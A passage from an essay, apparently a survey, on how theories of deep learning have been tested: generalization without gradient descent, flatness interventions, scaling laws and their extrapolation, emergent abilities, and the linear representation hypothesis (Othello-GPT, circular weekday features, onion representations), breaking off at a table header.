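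*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) went further and removed gradient descent. Its simplest method draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. With small training sets, the networks it found were about as accurate on new data as networks trained with SGD. The method is impractical for large training sets because random networks almost never fit them. If a random network had an even chance of classifying each example correctly in a two-class task, about one in 1,000 would fit ten examples, and about one in 10³⁰ would fit 100.

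This suggests that most weight settings that fit the data also generalize, at least in small problems. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces the effect to the architecture. It reports the same result with a different loss function, but not with an "unbiased learner", an architecture without the usual preference for simple functions. Chiang et al. had removed the bias of gradient descent but not that of the architecture.

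*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that this architectural bias can be enough for generalization. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and we draw a larger network of width W and depth D at random from those that fit n training examples. With high probability, the larger network's error is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 5, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, wdWD is 15,000, while the larger network has more than 90,000 weights. The bound is better than the number of weights would suggest because there are an enormous number of ways to build the small network into the larger one, and all of them generalize.

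The evidence so far refutes the claim that generalization always needs gradient descent, but neither it nor the proof rules out that SGD helps in practice. Nobody could run the random search on a large dataset, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes the question as open for wide and deep networks.

### Changing only one thing

An intervention is convincing only if it changes the intended property and leaves its rivals alone, and this rarely happens, whether researchers alter the loss, the optimizer or the fine-tuning data. The flatness experiment of Han and colleagues is a good example. In place of relative flatness itself, they rewarded the upper bound that is easier to compute. For each training example it equals

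‖W‖² × (1 − Σ p_c²) × ‖φ‖²

where W is the last layer's weights, p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and φ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer. A network can increase this product by growing its weights or by becoming less sure of its answers. The second factor is 0 for a fully confident prediction and 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely.

Han and colleagues controlled part of this by fixing the length of φ at 1 and capping the length of W at 50. These restrictions made no difference to normal training, but when training rewarded sharpness, accuracy fell as the cap rose. It was about 75% with a cap of 20, 60% with a cap of 50 and 50% with a cap of 100, although in the last case the network had not finished fitting its training data. Weight size and sharpness increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects on accuracy. This confound is serious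 because Harwani's results and those of Varma and colleagues both suggest that the size of the weights matters.

The recovery is also hard to interpret because Han and colleagues made other changes when they removed the reward in the CIFAR-10 run. They raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.1, began lowering it on a schedule, introduced weight decay and stopped fixing the length of φ. A run with these changes and the reward still in place would have helped show how much of the recovery came from removing the reward.

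Opazo also found a problem with the row shifts that inflate this upper bound without changing any prediction. Because of these shifts, training against the bound can push two copies of the same classifier toward different predictions, and with three or more classes, adjusting the strength of the reward generally can't fix this. In 45 paired tests, the predictions of copies with large shifts diverged after a single training step, but did not diverge with the centered version of the bound. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, generalization dropped substantially under the intervention and recovered afterward, so the harm to generalization seems real. The evidence for a delay specifically after memorization was less consistent, which makes the resemblance to grokking less certain.

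Flatness could also explain why the networks that Geiping and colleagues trained with full batches generalized, because the limit on the gradient and the gradient penalty they used both coincided with a flatter loss around the final weights. Harwani's design is cleaner because it varies SAM and weight decay independently, but SAM may not test flatness alone. Harwani cites an analysis in which SAM mainly penalizes the length of the gradient, not the curvature.

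## Predictions beyond the fitted range: tests of scaling laws

Scaling laws allow a simpler test than interventions on a network do, because they predict numbers. Researchers train many small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to forecast the loss of a model trained with far more compute. Training that model then tests the formula against a loss they could not have used to fit it. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits decades before Newton explained them.

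### The formula and how researchers fit it

The most widely used law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is never completely predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data.

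Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They chose the five constants E, A, B, α and β to minimize

sum over runs of Huber(ln predicted loss − ln measured loss)

The Huber function squares small errors but grows only linearly for errors above a threshold, here 0.001, so a few unusual runs have less influence. The sum can have several local minima, so the researchers started a search from every point on a grid and kept the best result.

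Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the constants:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to train on less text. The table gives the corrected formula's results for Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models with similar compute budgets.

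| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

To find the best size for a budget, replace D with C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, making the model 1% larger saves as much loss as the matching 1% cut in data adds. Solving for N gives

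N_opt ∝ C^a, with a = β/(α + β)

The corrected constants give a = 0.51.

### Two exponents for the same question

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. If compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 means the best model size grows about 155 times and the training text about 6 times. With an exponent of 0.5, both grow about 32 times. Kaplan's result influenced GPT-3 and several later models, and developers kept enlarging their models while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

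Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same compute budget. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of text and answered 67.6% of exam questions in 57 subjects correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed their prediction beforehand, and Kaplan's law implied that the larger model would do better. But laws with different exponents can predict the same best model size at a single budget, so Chinchilla's success is only indirect evidence for an exponent of 0.5. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer from Gopher, and they acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

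The two teams' exponents differed even though both had fitted their data carefully. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the cause was the learning rate (the step size), which Kaplan's team had lowered on the same long schedule however long the run was. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this by rebuilding Kaplan's setup and correcting it in stages. The results below are for one of their two datasets.

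| Setup | Exponent | Growth in best size per thousandfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, rebuilt | 0.835 | 320 times |
| Last layer's computation counted | 0.706 | 131 times |
| Warmup also shortened for small models | 0.602 | 64 times |
| Learning rate also lowered to match each run's length | 0.571 | 52 times |
| Constant learning rate, with optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 31 times |

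(The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and 0.73 is the value after a correction for batch size.)

The last layer turns a model's activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation by about 10% for the larger models in this experiment and by about 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which equals or exceeds the best total number of training tokens for some small models. These models had to train too long to get past warmup, so the best model size came out too low at small budgets and seemed to grow too steeply as the budget increased. Batches of half a million tokens caused a further problem because they left small models with only a few hundred training steps.

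Matching the learning rate to the length of each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row reaches Hoffmann's value even though the learning rate was never lowered. This is good evidence against Hoffmann's explanation of the gap, although it supports Hoffmann's exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to counting alone. Kaplan's team left out the embedding weights, which convert tokens into vectors. Pearce and Song approximate the total as

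total weights = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3)

where n is the number of weights without embeddings. For n = 1 million the omitted part is 83% of the total, and for n = 1 billion it is under 5%. Between those sizes n grows a thousandfold, but the total grows only about 180 times, so the same set of runs gives a steeper exponent when someone counts only n.

Pearce and Song then simulated Kaplan's study. They used Hoffmann's formula to generate losses for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counted weights Kaplan's way, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.74 with Kaplan's count and 0.49 with the other. On their account, Kaplan measured the slope correctly, but only for that size range. The relation between compute and n isn't a power law at small sizes, so a straight line fitted there could not be extrapolated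 to larger models.

Both explanations start with the same miscount but differ on how much it explains. They may differ partly because Pearce and Song explain the exponent of 0.73, which Kaplan had already corrected for batch size, whereas Porian and colleagues start from the uncorrected exponent. The counting explanation also held up in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies networks whose units communicate in pulses. Kaplan's way of counting gives an exponent of about 0.75 there too.

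Kaplan's law for loss against compute also had no floor E. Pearce and Song compare Kaplan's L ∝ C^−0.057 with Hoffmann's L − E ∝ C^−0.178. If the second is right, the slope that a floorless fit would measure is

0.178 × (L − E)/L

The slope is 0.089 when half of the loss lies above the floor, E, but only 0.014 at Chinchilla's predicted loss. A line fitted to small models without a floor is therefore too steep for large ones. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out E can also cause what looks like the opposite error, a fitted exponent less than half its correct size.

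### Refitting Hoffmann's data

Hoffmann's third estimate, 0.46, came from the formula itself and was inconsistent with Chinchilla, the model that the same team had built. The published constants imply that the best ratio at Chinchilla's compute budget is about 70 tokens per weight, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. A reader could have concluded from this discrepancy that the formula was wrong.

Besiroglu and colleagues found a different cause. They recovered the model sizes, compute budgets and losses of 240 runs from the positions and colors of dots in one of Hoffmann's plots, and fitted the same formula to them. Their constants give about 20 tokens per weight, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods. By my calculation, the best model size for Gopher's compute budget is about 72 billion weights under their fit, compared with 40 billion under Hoffmann's.

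Hoffmann's team confirmed that they had averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search stopped before reaching the minimum. The paper also printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, enough to raise the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. One warning sign was the implausibly narrow interval Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 runs.

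The failed prediction therefore counted against the auxiliary assumption that the search had finished, and the formula survived. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann's main conclusions also hold under other ways of counting weights and despite sizable errors in the data. However, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to repeat the fit, and that reasonable changes in procedure could alter the conclusion.

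### Changing what the experimenter measures

A critic can keep the same models but measure something people care about more than loss, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored at about chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. One example was GPT-3's arithmetic with three-digit numbers.

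Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jump in a model's performance often comes from how its answers are scored. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
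|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Under an all-or-nothing metric, steady progress on single tokens looks like no progress followed by a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues tested predictions of this explanation on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. The leaps mostly disappeared when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. When they used many more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. They also showed that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large benchmark, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, and produced artificial "emergence" in image models by choosing a harsh metric.

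This explains why many curves look sharp, but it is less help in forecasting them. If the true per-token accuracy p is 0.90 and the forecast is 0.945, which is 5% too high, the predicted score on ten-token answers is 57% instead of 35%. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until the training loss fell below some threshold, even with continuous metrics.

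Forecasters have split the prediction of accuracy into two steps. Marin's model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the openly released Delphi language models, describes the method. One fit predicts the probability that a model gives to correct answers, and an S-shaped curve fitted to other models converts this probability into accuracy. Below about 10²¹ operations, the accuracy of the Delphi models stays near chance while the probabilities improve smoothly.

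Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores stayed flat, jumped, fell or followed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on different text, could reverse which training data looked better. Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues, in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the difficulty in predicting scores to averaging, because a benchmark score combines questions that may follow very different curves. They propose modeling each question separately.

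None of this contradicts Hoffmann's formula, which does not predict accuracy. But this does count against the assumption, common among the formula's users, that a lower loss brings a predictable gain on any given task.

### A prize for exceptions

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. Paying outsiders to find exceptions is a sensible way to get adversarial tests, since people who believe in a trend are unlikely to be the best at imagining where it fails. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest awarded 11 third prizes and no grand or second prizes.

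In one winning task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3. In another, the prompt asks for a well-known saying with a different last word, and larger models more often gave the usual ending. A third adds "not" to multiple-choice questions, and larger models more often answered as if it weren't there. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes: a tendency to repeat memorized text, imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data, an easier task within the real one, and examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading.

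In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 540 billion weights and five times as much training compute as the largest in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse on only four of the 11 tasks, while on six it fell and then rose again. A plausible explanation is that small models can do neither the intended task nor the hidden easier one and so guess, medium models have learned to answer the question without "not", and large models also handle the "not".

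The exceptions therefore refuted the extrapolation that larger models always do better, but extending their downward trend would also have given wrong predictions for most of the tasks. The prize shows that performance does not improve with size on every task. Its results can't be used to estimate how common the exceptions are, because contestants searched for them and the organizers kept the best. The total loss of these models also kept falling with size throughout.

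### Changing a condition the law holds fixed

Hoffmann's formula includes the amount of training text but not its content, so using it means assuming that added text is drawn from the same distribution. With the corrected constants, each halving of the data term requires about 6.7 times as much text, because each additional random sample adds less new information.

In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analyzed a simple classifier that learns from a teacher network and derived its error when training keeps only the most informative examples. If the examples are ranked well enough and selection becomes stricter as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each halving of the error then requires adding a fixed number of examples instead of multiplying their number by a fixed factor. It is better to keep the hard examples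 when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce.

"Beyond neural scaling laws: beating power law scaling via data pruning" (Sorscher et al., 2022) found better-than-power-law scaling in image classifiers, but the practical gains were smaller than its theory allows. Most of the methods it tested for ranking training images worked poorly on ImageNet. The paper's own method, which groups similar images and treats those far from a group's center as hard, could drop about 20% of the training images without losing accuracy. A defender of scaling laws can fairly say that the original formula doesn't cover selected data, but then the exponent depends on both the network and how the data was collected, so a theory that derives it from the architecture alone cannot be right.

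Another condition is what happens after pretraining, the first, general stage of training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report a case where a model with a lower pretraining loss was a worse starting point for fine-tuning. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. They found a similar pattern in smaller models they trained themselves.

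Their explanation is that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this without fine-tuning, they added random noise to the weights, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per weight, 150 times the compute-optimal ratio under Hoffmann's law, so the result may not matter for a large model trained near that ratio. Developers do train small models this long, though, because they are cheap to run. More generally, a theory of fine-tuning must account for something that pretraining loss leaves out, and researchers can measure sensitivity to noise before fine-tuning.

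### More constants, less risk

When a measured curve bends, the obvious remedy is a formula that can bend. Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), propose

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the loss or error and x is the amount of data, compute or weights. The first part is an ordinary power law with a floor. Each factor in the product adds a break at x = dᵢ, where the slope changes by cᵢ, more gradually if fᵢ is larger. With no breaks the formula has three constants, and each break adds three more. The formula can fit curves that a simple power law can't, including some that fall, flatten and fall again.

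The ordinary law is the special case of the broken law in which every cᵢ is zero, so the broken law can never fit the same data worse, and a better fit is not evidence for it. In Popper's terms, the broken law rules out fewer outcomes. Caballero and colleagues therefore judge their formula mainly by extrapolation and report good results on a wide range of tasks. Extrapolation is the right test if the experimenter fixes the number of breaks before looking at the held-out points.

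A smoothly broken power law can't predict a break that lies beyond the data used to fit it. Suppose a break with c = 0.5 and f = 0.5 lies at 100 times the largest x in the fit. Within the fitted range, it changes the part of the loss above the floor by at most 0.0025%, which no experiment would detect. At 10,000 times the largest x, it makes that part about ten times smaller than it would be without the break. The curves with and without the break fit the data equally well, so the forecast depends on assuming that no further break occurs.

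Even formulas with few constants can fit the same data and disagree beyond it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to test scores during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. One curve rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and the other levels off. Both matched the scores over the measured range, and the paper warns that its fitted ceilings do not establish where performance will stop improving.

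*Skaling* (2026) tests a more modest extension, in which one extra constant lets the size and data terms interact. It holds out the eight runs that used the most compute at each ratio of tokens to weights, and fits every competing formula once to the same lower-compute runs. This tests whether the extra constant improves predictions for runs that were not used to fit it.

### How far current laws extrapolate

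The best predictions have errors below 1%. Before training its largest Delphi model, with 25 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens, Marin published a forecast of the final loss based on runs with about 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied Hoffmann's kind of law to models of particle collisions. It fitted the law to 136 combinations of size and budget, then predicted five later models, the largest of which used 113 times the compute of any in the fit. The worst error was 0.66%. At ten times the fitted compute, the spiking networks had a loss of 2.76 against a prediction of 2.74. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a run at eight times the fitted compute fell on the predicted curve.

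Scoring a forecast by its error as a percentage of the total loss is generous, because most of the loss is the floor, E. At Chinchilla's size, the corrected formula puts E at 92% of the loss, and a 1% error in the total loss corresponds to a factor of about two in compute. Marin's forecast looks good even when its error is compared with the expected change in loss. With Hoffmann's corrected constants as a rough guide, going from 3 × 10²⁰ to 10²³ operations would lower the loss by about 16%, so an error of 0.2% is about an eightieth of the change. Luck may have played a part, since *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that different random starting weights alone can change the loss by up to 4%, although the variation may be smaller in a carefully controlled set of models.

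Other predictions were less accurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula fitted all of Hoffmann's runs well, including the largest. The formula did much worse when it was fitted only to low-compute runs and used to predict runs with up to 50 times the largest compute in the fit, and the error grew with the gap in compute. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, forecasts for a later stage of training also get worse when the fit leaves out the largest of the small runs, and the fit breaks down as the range of budgets shrinks further.

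A change in the ratio of tokens to weights can also break a forecast. Suppose every run in the fit uses 20 tokens per weight and α equals β. The formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α

The data then determine only the combined constant in brackets, and any split between A and B fits equally well. Forecasts at 20 tokens per weight are unaffected, but forecasts at 200 depend on the split. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), Hoffmann's formula, when fitted to a single ratio, explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan's explained 50%. Including several ratios in the small runs is a precaution that takes little extra compute.

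Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested the fitting step. They used a standard search to fit Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of runs, including Marin's. Then they looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well but gave the highest or lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest compute used in the runs. The compute required to reach a given target loss differed between the two extremes by a factor of between 14 and 146.

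Part of that range comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. To rule this out, Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest error any point in a box could have, and discards boxes that can't beat the best fit so far. It can prove that a fit is nearly optimal. On artificial data with a simpler formula, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75. They didn't have enough computing power to prove such ranges for the five-constant formula at equally tight tolerances.

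Marin's success is consistent with this. The extremes are the fits that differ most among those an adversary could find, and most good fits may lie close together. But an accurate forecast from one good fit doesn't show that the data had ruled out the others.

As of late 2026, researchers who keep the recipe fixed can often predict a language model's loss to within about 1% at ten to a few hundred times the fitted compute. Forecasts are much less certain when they concern new ratios of tokens to weights, accuracy on particular tasks, or how much compute a new method will save. For example, the study of model growth estimates that its method cuts compute by a factor of 1.6 at 10²⁰ operations and extrapolates this to 2.7 at 10²⁵, which is thousands of times the compute of its largest run.

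Accurate forecasts are also weak evidence of why a scaling law holds. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained models to predict random walks on graphs, which lack the grammar and meaning of language. Power laws fit the models' losses nearly as well as those on real text, and sometimes better. Any theory that derives scaling laws from structure specific to language has to explain why they also appear in this null control.

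## Searches inside networks for concepts that are not directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of their activations. Unlike a scaling law, which predicts a network's loss, it describes the network's internals. Many methods for interpreting and steering language models rely on it.

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the weak claim that some concepts are directions from the strong claim that all of them are. The weak claim has plenty of support, since researchers have found directions for concepts including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. One solid exception refutes the strong claim. Examples that fit it support it much less because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, evidence that one concept is linear doesn't justify the claim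 that another one is.

### Reading, steering and use

Someone who calls a concept "linear" may be making any of three claims, and different observations would refute them.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the concept from the activations | The best linear probe does poorly on new inputs, although a nonlinear probe does well |
| Adding a vector to the activations changes the concept | No vector produces the predicted change in output without also changing unrelated concepts |
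| The network itself uses the direction | The output stays the same when an experimenter erases the direction or moves the activations along it |

The last observation is less decisive if the network keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the first two claims precise. A language model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

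ln [ P("queen") / P("king") ] = λ · [ γ("queen") − γ("king") ]

The right-hand side is linear in λ whatever the weights are, so a linear probe at the last layer that tells whether the model favors "queen" or "king" is not evidence for the hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, the differences for king and queen, man and woman, and every similar pair all point the same way, which could be false. If they do point the same way, one direction works as a probe for all the pairs.

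Steering requires a second vector. It must have a positive inner product with the gender direction and an inner product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. Adding a positive multiple of it then raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Park and colleagues found such directions for various concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

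These proofs apply at the last layer, where the formula above is the only step between the activations and the output. More nonlinear processing follows earlier layers, so experiments are needed to determine whether reading and steering work there, and whether the network itself uses the direction.

Claims about angles between concepts need an extra assumption. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we replace every word vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) and adjust λ to compensate, the model predicts exactly the same words, but the angle between the concepts drops from 90° to 45°. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different rule for which representations are equivalent. Park and colleagues choose a measure of angle that puts independent concepts at right angles. However,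 *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Null controls are meant to catch this kind of result.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

The best-known apparent exception came from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and capture the opponent's discs by enclosing them in a line, which changes their color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Given only the list of moves, it had to predict a legal next move. It predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time. When they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was 0.02%, so the model had not simply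 memorized games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%, against about 25% on the untrained network. The activations seemed to encode the board state, but not linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white.

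| Labels | Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if the player about to move is Black and −1 if White. The disc is black when s × t = +1. A linear probe on s and t computes as + bt + c, which would have to be positive for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative for the two white ones, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is impossible because the probe's values sum to 2c in both pairs, and 2c cannot be both positive and negative. On average, about 47% of the squares are empty. A probe that recognized the empty squares and guessed the color of the discs on the rest would be right about 74% of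 the time, close to the 75% that the linear probe achieved.

Both teams also tested whether the network's representation of the board affects its predictions. They edited the activations to represent a board with one disc's color changed, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. Without an edit, the network averaged 2.72 errors per position. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matches the new board, reduced this to 0.12. Adding a single "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer reduced it to 0.10.

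The network may use more than its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found more and more positions where the correct legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network may combine the board with some shortcut.

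Relabeling is a good defense here, although it is generally suspicious after a failed test because a defender could try labels until one works. The new labels follow from a simple rule that doesn't refer to the activations, they led to a steering method that worked, and some parts of the network turned out to attend only to "my" moves or only to "yours". However, "black" is a human concept that a nonlinear probe can read, yet it isn't a direction. The strong form therefore survives only as a claim about the variables the network itself uses, which researchers have to discover. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) adds evidence that language models trained on Othello moves represent the board, which is a separate question from whether that representation is linear.

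### Weekdays on a circle

If a network placed the days of the week in order along a line, from Monday to Sunday, then Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. No arrangement on a line can put all neighboring days the same distance apart, because each step to the next day would have to be +d or −d, and seven such steps can't add up to zero. On a circle, the days can be evenly spaced, 51.4° apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so distinguishing Tuesday from Sunday requires the second coordinate. With both coordinates, "two days later" is the same 103° turn for every day. For example, it moves Saturday from 257° to 360°, which is Monday.

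Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that are not single directions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude is reducible if the two are independent, as they might be. A feature with a separate direction for each breed of dog is also reducible, because its parts are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way. On a unit circle, for example, the coordinates are not independent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1.

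To find candidates for concepts that are not single directions, researchers grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster for irreducibility. The clusters for weekdays, months and years, which the researchers had already noticed by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

They then tested two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama answered 29.

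1. Fit a linear map from the activations on the word "Monday" (or whichever day the question names) to a point on an ideal circle.
2. Replace that point with the point for another day, such as Thursday.
3. Set everything else in those activations to its average over all the questions, so that no other copy of the day can interfere.
4. Check whether the answer changes to the one for Thursday.

In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all the activations on that word. When they moved the point across the plane, including to positions that don't correspond to any day, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

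This is good evidence that two dimensions are enough to control the answer, and it counts against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. But finding a circle doesn't prove that a model calculates with it. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions right, when guessing would get 7. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama does such calculations by ordinary base-10 addition, so the circle may supply the day to the calculation without being where the addition happens. Engels and colleagues also found few other irreducible features that they could interpret, and don't know whether few exist or their search missed them.

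### Storage by magnitude

A more radical exception comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector as their memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and repeat them. They expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, but in small networks they found that the position determined the size of a symbol's vector instead of its direction. They call this an onion representation.

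For example, a single number can store a sequence of As and Bs this way. Let A be +1 and B be −1, with the first symbol multiplied by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence ABA then sums to 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. The sign gives the first symbol, and since 0.91 is positive, that symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so the second is B, and adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so the third is A.

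No linear probe can read the second symbol from this number. If we ignore the third symbol, the number can be −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 or 1.1, and the second symbol is B, A, B and A respectively, so no single threshold separates the As from the Bs. Yet adding 0.2 changes the second symbol from B to A whatever the first symbol is. So a concept may be impossible to read linearly even if an experimenter can change it by adding a vector, and steering experiments therefore can't replace probing experiments.

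Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by editing the memory of trained networks and checking whether the networks then repeated the intended sequence. All the networks got at least 95% of sequences exactly right on the original task.

| Edit based on | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
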